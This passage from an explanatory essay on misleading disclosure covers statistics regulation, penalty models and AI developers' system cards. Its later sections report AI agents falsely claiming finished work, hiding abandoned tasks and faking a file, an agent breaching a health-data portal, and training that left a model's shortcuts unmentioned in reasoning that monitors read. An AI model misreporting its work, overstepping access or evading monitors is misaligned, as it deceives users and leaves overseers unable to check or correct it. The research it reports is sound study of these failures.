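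Another approach, the one Saul influenced most, looked at what the audience would believe. In the paper's invented example, a minister says that the average court case took three weeks in 2010 and ten weeks in 2019. Both figures are correct, but the 2010 figure counts only time in court, while the 2019 figure includes delays. Measured the same way, the average rose only from nine weeks to ten. A listener who learned this might well stop thinking that the courts had become much less efficient. This approach is difficult to apply because the regulator can't survey the public about every speech.

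The third approach was to look for warning signs from past cases, such as selective data, a badly chosen graph axis or an exaggerated causal claim, which are easier to observe than anyone's thoughts. The regulator combined all three approaches. Its first definition covered uses of statistics "likely to leave a reasonable person believing something" that the full statistical evidence would not support.

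The Office for Statistics Regulation then held a seminar with Saul, other philosophers and two regulators, Ofcom and the Advertising Standards Authority. Its follow-up paper, *Misleadingness* (2021), dropped intention from the test because the philosophers and regulators thought judging it was difficult, subjective and likely to cause needless controversy. The Advertising Standards Authority already judged advertisements by their likely effect on consumers. The statistics regulator still asks whether a claim came from a prepared speech or whether the speaker repeated it, but only to decide how serious the problem is. The new definition also replaced "a reasonable person" with "audiences" and "full" evidence with "relevant" evidence.

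Saul later introduced the regulator to her doctoral student Kyle Adams, who questioned whether a definition should depend on what audiences believe. The regulator illustrates Adams's point by imagining a finding that offices with pink sticky notes have higher staff turnover. Two managers might both conclude that the notes cause people to leave. One stops buying them, while the other, who thinks high turnover is healthy, buys more. Statistics cannot show whether high turnover is good, so Adams suggested that the regulator consider only factual claims. The regulator does not mention that neither manager has good evidence that the notes cause anything.

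The latest definition comes from the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What does OSR think about misleadingness* (2024). It begins "We are concerned when", and the rest of its wording has four parts:

- "on a question of significant public interest": Adams pointed out that a claim can mislead even if few people care about the subject. The regulator agreed that this condition was really a guide to when it should intervene, but kept it.
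- "statistics are used to communicate a descriptive statement": this leaves out opinions about what people ought to do.
- "that the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support": if interest rates fell in April but were still higher than in January, "interest rates are falling" could mislead people.
- "despite otherwise being an accurate statement": this separates misleading claims from plain errors, such as saying that those interest rates were at an all-time low.

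To apply this definition, the regulator has to decide what a statement means to ordinary people, although the definition doesn't mention the audience. In 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that "debt is falling". Official forecasts showed debt falling as a share of the economy from 2024–25, but in October 2023 it was still at a record high of 97.8 per cent. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded that the average person would have thought debt was already falling or that the government's decisions had reduced it, and neither was true. The regulator still uses the idea of a reasonable person to explain decisions like this.

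### A misleading chart with correct figures

In November 2025, the Conservative Party posted a bar chart on the social media site X comparing the number of new homes in England under the Conservatives and under Labour. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annual review of casework 2025/26* (2026), both figures were accurate. There were 221,409 new homes in 2023/24 and 208,600 in 2024/25, a fall of about 6 per cent. But the chart's vertical axis did not start at zero, and the Conservatives' bar was about twice as tall as Labour's. An axis that started at about 196,000 would have had this effect:

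(221,409 − 196,000) ÷ (208,600 − 196,000) ≈ 2

The chart's labels were also misleading because they presented 2024/25 as a year under Labour, although the Conservatives were in office for its first three months.

The Office for Statistics Regulation judged that the chart fell short of its standards for the public use of statistics, which it had introduced the month before. Under these standards, public bodies should communicate figures clearly, accurately and with integrity. The party did not change the chart, and people viewed the post more than 3.3 million times. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, published the regulator's opinion beside a correctly drawn version. The case shows that the regulator can do little when a speaker ignores it, even if its definition of a misleading disclosure is sound.

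### Whether to punish untruth or deception

Regulators could in theory punish speakers for departing from the literal truth, for leaving people with false beliefs, or for both. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, modelled how each kind of penalty would change what people say. The model's sender wants to make a good impression, and has a payoff with three parts:

payoff = audience's belief − (c ÷ 2) × (report − literal truth)² − (e ÷ 2) × (audience's belief − sender's own belief)²

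The sender gains from a more favourable belief but is penalised for untruth and for deception. The penalty for untruth grows with *c*, and the penalty for deception grows with *e*. Untruth here means any departure from what the language prescribes, even if it misleads nobody. In the model, the language is imperfect, so a literally true report can give the wrong impression.

Suppose an estate agent has to score houses with an official checklist that ignores damp. Two houses both score 80, but the agent knows that one of them is damp and deserves 50. If the law punishes only untruth, the agent will exaggerate both scores by the same amount, and buyers won't be able to tell the houses apart. A harsher penalty will reduce the exaggeration, but buyers still won't learn about the damp.

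If the law instead punishes deception very heavily while tolerating some untruth, the agent might report 90 for the dry house and 60 for the damp one. Both scores are false by the checklist, but buyers who know that agents add ten points will subtract them and get the true scores. The penalty for deception can even increase the exaggeration, because buyers respond more to informative scores and the agent gains more from each extra point.

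The table applies Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas to a sender who knows the truth exactly and uses a language whose errors vary as much as the truth does. Exaggeration is measured in standard deviations of the truth.

| Penalty for untruth (*c*) | Penalty for deception (*e*) | Audience's remaining uncertainty | Average exaggeration | Average penalty paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.13 |
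| 10 | 0 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 10 | 28% | 0.06 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 10 | Almost none | 100 | 50 |

A high penalty for deception makes reports much more informative. Adding a high penalty for untruth makes them somewhat less so, because it punishes the agent for mentioning damp that the checklist ignores. It also more than doubles the average penalty paid. But a tiny penalty for untruth leads to extreme exaggeration and heavy penalties for the sender. Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore favour very high penalties for deception and a moderate penalty for untruth, which should be lower when the language is less precise. They add that extra penalties for statements that are both untrue and deceptive could, in theory, almost eliminate the sender's costs.

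This advice depends on several assumptions. One is that language is imperfect; if it were perfect, a heavy penalty for untruth would be enough. The model also assumes that uncertainty follows a bell curve, and it covers only linear rules for reports and beliefs, so other ways of communicating might work better.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the audience is rational and knows how much the sender gains from a favourable belief. Real home buyers might not know that agents add ten points, and Enke's participants often failed to correct for a selection rule even after passing a quiz on it. Bertomeu and Cheynel themselves found that penalties for untruth can improve communication when the audience doesn't know how much the sender gains. The model is therefore a better argument against punishing every literal untruth than for tolerating exaggeration aimed at the general public.

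### Three tests of one announcement

To penalize deception, someone must also find out what people believed, which is much harder than checking a statement against the facts. Suppose a scooter company announces, "None of our batteries caught fire in 500 hours of laboratory tests." The statement is true, but the company knows that 12 batteries have caught fire in customers' homes.

Under a falsity test, an investigator would check the laboratory's records and find nothing wrong. Under a likely-belief test, the announcement is misleading because a reasonable customer would probably conclude that the company knew of no fires. Under an actual-effect test, the investigator would have to find out what customers really believed. If 700 of 1,000 buyers thought there had been no fires, and 200 of those 700 would otherwise not have bought a scooter, the announcement deceived 700 people and changed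 200 decisions.

The results vary if the facts change slightly:

| What happens | Falsity | Likely belief | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes the announcement and buyers believe it | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A newspaper unexpectedly reports the fires before anyone reads the announcement | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The company calls its scooter "the safest object in the universe" and nobody takes this literally | Fails | Passes | Passes |
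| The company says nothing about fires, and buyers assume there were none | Passes | Fails if buyers could reasonably expect to hear of fires | Fails |

The falsity test is easy to apply and predictable, but it misses companies that mislead with true statements and punishes harmless boasts. The actual-effect test measures the harm directly, but usually only after it has happened, and it excuses a company whose misleading disclosure happens to deceive no one. The likely-belief test avoids these problems, and would also catch a company that mentioned the fires only on page 300, much as the buried facts doctrine does. But investigators may mistake their own reading for everyone else's. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that European and British consumer law lets them use their own judgement about the average consumer without conducting a survey.

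A legal system can use different tests for different purposes. Bertomeu and Cheynel note that the SEC can penalise a company for an important misstatement without proving that investors relied on it, while courts typically base damages on the losses the misstatement caused. Similarly, a regulator could order the scooter company to correct its announcement because of what buyers were likely to believe, and a court could compensate only the 200 who would not have bought a scooter if they had known about the fires.

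## How AI developers and AI systems report

Most large AI developers publish a system card when they release a model. It describes what the model can do, how they tested it and what safeguards they added. The card also gives a conclusion about risk, and the reader has to judge whether the test results support it. This is a harder version of the problem facing a customer who reads that a scooter's batteries survived 500 hours of laboratory tests and has to work out what this means for a battery charging in the hall.

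### One claim about biological weapons

Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two levels of this ability. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new kind. In November 2026 Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, and decided that it had not reached CB-2.

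Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new card, quotes some of the evidence. Participants used the model to work on a problem about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or on one about rare earths, presumably as harmless stand-ins for weapons research. Some of the results sound alarming:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. For an earlier model, Opus 5.5, the figure was 8.4.
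- In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model.

Others are reassuring:

- No report, with this model or any before it, had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

Fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, 7.5 times the 16 hours the participants were asked about. So the model may save experts a lot of time and still produce plans that would not work. To conclude "not CB-2" from this, a reader needs to know how hard the testers pushed the model, what result would have crossed the threshold, and what people could have done without the model.

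| What the reader needs | What the quoted passages give |
|---|---|
| How hard the testers pushed | Expert users, but also "significant operational issues" with the product and its tools |
| The threshold | No score that would have counted as CB-2 |
| The comparison | A figure for an earlier model, and estimates of how people would have done unaided |

The operational issues matter because a team that loses hours to faulty software may get less out of a model than a patient attacker would. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of such tests, which may not reveal everything a system can do. Anthropic deserves credit for mentioning the problem, which readers could not have guessed from the scores. The comparison is usable but weak, because it relies on an estimate, and a second group working without the model would have been better evidence.

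The threshold is the weakest part. Mowshowitz asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold", and complains that such decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes". He agrees with this decision but worries that later models will each be only modestly better than the last, so no single card will ever seem to justify a new conclusion.

Anthropic could answer that no single number captures what a rare expert contributes, and that a fixed score would soon become another crude performance indicator. According to *Section 2*, an outsider's summary of an earlier card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion harder for others to check. Anthropic could keep the overall assessment and still say beforehand what pattern of results would change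 its conclusion.

Anthropic has been candid about its doubts. In the opening pages of the Mythos 5 card in June 2026, it called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. In September, it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and again said so in the opening pages.

Some cards rely almost entirely on a comparison with another model. Anthropic concluded that a smaller model, Sonnet 5, had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research because Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. The argument is sound if Mythos 5 was itself below the threshold and the tests measure the right abilities, but any mistake about Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5. Judgements about this kind of risk are now disputed. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 and autonomy, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that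 AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

### What reviewers found missing in 2025

Complaints like these are easier to weigh against an agreed list of what a report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for tests of chemical and biological abilities, drawn up after consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and campaign groups. Its 28 criteria cover the three links above and much else, including how many questions a test had, who marked the answers and how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before release. The standard applies only to reporting, so a poor test could score well if the developer described it fully.

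In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these partly because they were unusually detailed. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but they met far fewer for any single test. OpenAI's report, for example, met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another.

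One of their examples shows how a correct score can mislead. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a test on fixing problems in virology experiments, using a version in which the model picks one right answer from several. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which they have to find every right answer:

| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
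|---|---|---|
| Pick one right answer | 59% | 59% |
| Find every right answer | 35% | 44% |

Anyone who saw only the first row would conclude that o3 was no better at this than o1. The easier version may have been too easy to show a difference between them. OpenAI almost certainly did not mean to hide the difference, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. For another test in the same report, OpenAI explained clearly how and why it had changed the format.

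Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of older Gemini models, which showed that the new model was somewhat better, but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Both comparisons were fair, but only the one with experts would worry most readers. Anthropic reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without printing an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required reasoning or just looking things up.

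None of the three reports fully described how the testers had tried to get the model to perform at its best. None stated what evidence would have shown its conclusions were wrong, which is essentially what Mowshowitz was still asking for in November 2026.

Developers have good reason to leave some of this out, because a detailed account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This is a form of O'Neill's intelligent accountability.

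### How long the cards are

Other details get lost because the cards are so long. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns the cards of 28 models into trading cards so that people can compare them, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take nearly two hours.

Mowshowitz writes that he has read so many of these cards that he now concentrates on what is new, though his review of the Mythos 5.2 card still has 37 headings. Comparing each report with the previous one is a sensible way to read it, and *Lazy Prices* found that most investors failed to do this.

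The length of Anthropic's September card does not show that anyone is burying anything. The card does well on the rough test of whether a discloser would object to moving the awkward sentence to the front. Its executive summary discloses that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and explains that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. A summary cannot hold the chain of evidence behind each conclusion, but AI tools can find it in the 300 pages if the reader knows what to ask for.

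Developers can also publish long cards and still say nothing about other subjects. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, on subjects such as training data, the model's basic design and its effects after release. The average score was 41, down 17 points from the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The researchers had changed the indicators, partly to give credit only for information that people could use, and had added companies they had never scored before, so the drop does not by itself show that companies had become more secretive. A company that published the same material two years running could have lost points. But the tougher marking cannot explain why only 30 per cent of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to send in a report of their own, compared with 74 per cent in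 the previous round.

Some of the missing information may be going to governments and safety institutes rather than to the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, found that model providers increasingly share information privately and that progress on public disclosure is uneven. Private reporting can give the evidence to people who understand it, but everyone else then has to trust what those people say about it.

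### Reports that come too late

A reader also needs the report before deciding whether to use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 on the day they released the models. Google let the public try an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, published a short model card about three weeks later, and published the fuller report that Reed and colleagues studied on 27 June. Google's defence was that the first version was only an experiment, but this made little difference to the people using it. Those who knew that developers usually publish safety tests at release might have assumed that Google had nothing important to report, while the rest were uninformed.

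Publishing a system card on the day of release is better than publishing it later, but it still gives outsiders no time to object. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. Mowshowitz's review came out two days later, which is fast for a document of that size, but people were already using the models by then. So it is useful to know how long the company's own staff had to think about the results, since a card that appears on time may still rest on tests they finished interpreting the night before.

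Delay matters more when something has already gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay alone does not show why it happened, and working out what an agent has done can take time. OpenAI has since become more open about such cases. By mid-October it had published 19 accounts of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

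*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) explains that California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026, and that New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027. At least 63 days passed between the Medicare breach in June and Australia learning of it in September. The comparison is rough, because legal deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. Neither law would necessarily have helped Australia, because both require reports to authorities in the state concerned, and a breach with minor effects might not count as critical.

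A 72-hour deadline also has a drawback. After three days a company may know that its agent entered a system but not what the agent copied, and a report that mentions only the entry could falsely reassure people. The company can avoid this by stating what it doesn't yet know and correcting the report when it finds out.

### Perplexity as a measure of danger

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

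Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gave the *n* words that actually came next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, then:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>))<sup>1/n</sup>

Suppose the passage has four words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better predictor would have a lower perplexity.

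Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, and an auditor with the same model and passage would get the same answer. "Replacing rare expert talent" has none of these advantages as a measure.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

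The first and third objections are connected. Months of practice at breaking into computer systems could make a model far more dangerous without making it any better at predicting the next word of a novel. Two models with a perplexity of 4 might therefore have very different abilities, and a company that had reached the limit would have good reason to develop the abilities that the limit doesn't cover. The company would also want to game the test by making its model look worse, for example by making it bad at predicting the kind of text used in the test while leaving its other skills alone.

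These objections are strong against using perplexity by itself, but weaker against publishing it alongside other measures, as Kaplan did. Perplexity is still worth knowing, provided that nobody mistakes it for a measure of the model's quality.

### A penalty that tidied up the record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes how this record can become unreliable. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

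A monitor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning could have truthfully announced a 61 per cent improvement. The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give the total number of shortcuts the model took. But the second figure is enough to show that the first is a bad guide to the model's behaviour. The training had changed what the model wrote about its behaviour more than it had changed the behaviour itself.

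The penalty made the model less likely to write reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, and this could happen without the model meaning to hide anything. Google presented the episode as an example of why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google did not have to publish its mistake, but because it did, other developers can now check for the same one.

### Safety cases and the lesson of the Nimrod

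System cards tend to give results and conclusions and leave readers to supply the argument that connects them. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, which are supposed to contain that argument. A safety case states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

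A safety case for the biological risk above might run like this:

1. Releasing the model will not give anyone the expert help they would need to make a new kind of weapon.
2. This is because the exercises with expert teams measured that kind of help,
3. the testers got as much out of the model as a determined attacker would,
4. the results fell below a level that the company had fixed in advance, and
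5. the safeguards block whatever dangerous help remains.

Setting out the argument in steps makes its gaps easy to see. The faulty software is a problem for the third step, and Mowshowitz's question is about the fourth. A critic can accept four of the steps and dispute the other, which is difficult when the whole argument is "we judge that the model falls short of the threshold".

A safety case can also make people more confident than they should be. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped onto a very hot pipe. The danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

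BAE Systems had spent several years preparing a multi-volume safety case for the Ministry of Defence to find hazards of this sort in the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. When BAE Systems handed it over, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified, but the company presented the task as complete. The ministry's team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not look closely enough to notice.

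Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. AI developers may be more prone to this mistake than the Nimrod's engineers were, because they have a launch date in mind and no 30-year record to reassure them or anyone else. OpenAI's reviews will be most useful if the reviewers have time to look for what the argument omits and the power to stop a release.

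### Three ways an AI system can mislead

AI systems now write many reports themselves. They summarise evidence for patients and investors, and tell their users what they have done. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, sort the ways in which these outputs can mislead into three:

- **Fabrication** is producing false content, such as an invented citation.
- **Omission** is failing to provide relevant truths, such as a caveat.
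- **Pragmatic distortion** is producing technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implicature. In a person, this would be paltering.

They count an output as deceptive if it systematically gives people false beliefs, whatever produced it. In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model might lack the facts, it might have learned in training that people reward agreement, or it might be pursuing some goal that the false belief serves. The output and the user's mistake would be the same in each case, so finding out which explanation is right takes further evidence, such as whether the model's answers change when its incentives are changed.

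Shi and colleagues looked at 50 tests of deception in language models. All 50 covered fabrication, nine covered omission and only three touched on pragmatic distortion, which was not the main subject of any. Tests for distortion are much harder to automate than tests for fabrication, because they require a judgement about what a reader would infer rather than a list of facts to check answers against.

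*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by keeping the facts fixed. It uses 160 scenarios in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each describes a person facing a decision and lists six facts, three in favour and three against. A model summarises the facts twice. The first time, it is told to write a neutral summary. The second time, it is given a role and told what its employer wants, such as more people taking up a financial product. It is never told to deceive anyone. Any difference between the two summaries shows what the goal has changed.

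The researchers tested eight models, some both with and without a reasoning mode, making 12 versions in all. The table averages their published scores. A positive score means the goal moved the summary in the employer's favour or, for numbers, that the summary left more of them out.

| Aspect of the summary | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Including more of the good facts than the bad | 0.006 |
| Leaving out numbers | 0.016 |
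| Giving the good facts more of the words | 0.056 |
| Putting good facts before bad ones | 0.106 |
| Describing facts in favourable language | 0.202 |

The models hardly ever dropped a fact, and even with a goal they included 98.5 per cent of the unfavourable ones. A fact-checker, or a program that ticked off the six facts, would have found almost nothing wrong. But all 12 versions shifted their language significantly, and 11 shifted the order. Three favourable facts and three unfavourable ones make nine pairs, so a shift of 0.106 in order means that the favourable fact came first in about one more pair than before. The shift in language is equivalent to rewording about one fact in five from neutral to favourable, such as by describing a maximum cost as "just $8,900".

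The effect was strongest in scenarios about the media, the workplace and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal scenarios. Letting models reason first made some more slanted and others less. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version had the lowest scores, but newer models have since replaced them.

Whether any of this deceives people depends on what they think they are reading. A customer who recognises a sales pitch will expect the good news first, but one who thinks she is reading impartial advice will not. An AI assistant on a bank's website can easily look impartial. The scores also measure only the wording of the summaries, not what readers came to believe. They came from a small language model, although the researchers checked a sample of its ratings by hand.

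AI systems that are free to lie do not seem to use misleading truths more often than falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade someone to choose a particular answer. The AI systems made false statements in 51 per cent of their conversations and true but misleading ones in 37 per cent. For human persuaders, the figures were 49 and 25 per cent. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. Misleading statements were associated with successful persuasion even after the study controlled for the other tactics it recorded.

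This is more consistent with JANUS than it may seem. Models state falsehoods when they can, and slant the order and wording when the facts are fixed. All 50 tests in Shi and colleagues' survey checked for stated falsehoods. If developers get better at training models not to state them, distortion may make up more of the deception that remains. The count of misleading statements is unreliable, because judges, whether human or AI, agreed less about what was misleading than about any other label.

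### Agents that report on their own work

An agent's user is in a weaker position than the reader of a summary, because she usually sees only the agent's own account of what it did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared such accounts with the record of what had happened. It gave nine models 477 everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music applications, each with some kind of pressure, such as a corrupted file or a notice forbidding part of what the user had asked for. An honest answer was always available. Another model then judged whether the agent had materially misled the user, and admitting failure did not count as deception.

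The share of misleading runs ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 1.7 per cent. Of the 414 cases the judge could classify, 343 were outright falsehoods, 69 were concealments and two were evasive statements. In one falsehood, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted searches while clearing an inbox, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted everything. In one concealment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist but gave up on removing others after a notice threatened its future use. It told the user about the additions and marked the task as complete, but did not mention the abandoned removals.

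The second report is the kind of half-truth people tell, and it is harder to catch because every sentence in it is accurate. That may be one reason the total includes so few such cases. The judge was also one of the nine models tested and may have missed subtler cases.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found the opposite balance in an older model, Llama 3.1 70B. When a scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to, its answers averaged 50 out of 100 for omission and only 6 for fabrication. The judge sometimes counted the absence of an unimportant detail as an omission, so the omission score is probably too high. Luikham also meant to study distortion but had trouble getting the model to produce examples. The two experiments suggest that the mix of omission and fabrication depends heavily on the task, because an agent with a job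 to finish is under pressure to claim success, while a model answering a question can often leave the awkward part out.

False reports may be easier to fix than true but slanted ones. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), researchers asked models to write programs that predict risks, such as whether a child will come to harm, and checked how the models described their own code. When the prompt included background information about the problem, the first set of models misdescribed their code in 8.1 per cent of answers, and a more advanced set did so in 0.15 per cent. Nobody has yet shown a comparable fall for true but slanted answers.

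The way developers score their agents can also reward false reports. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, agents had to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the label would not open. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file with the original file's name, sent it to the friend and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task.
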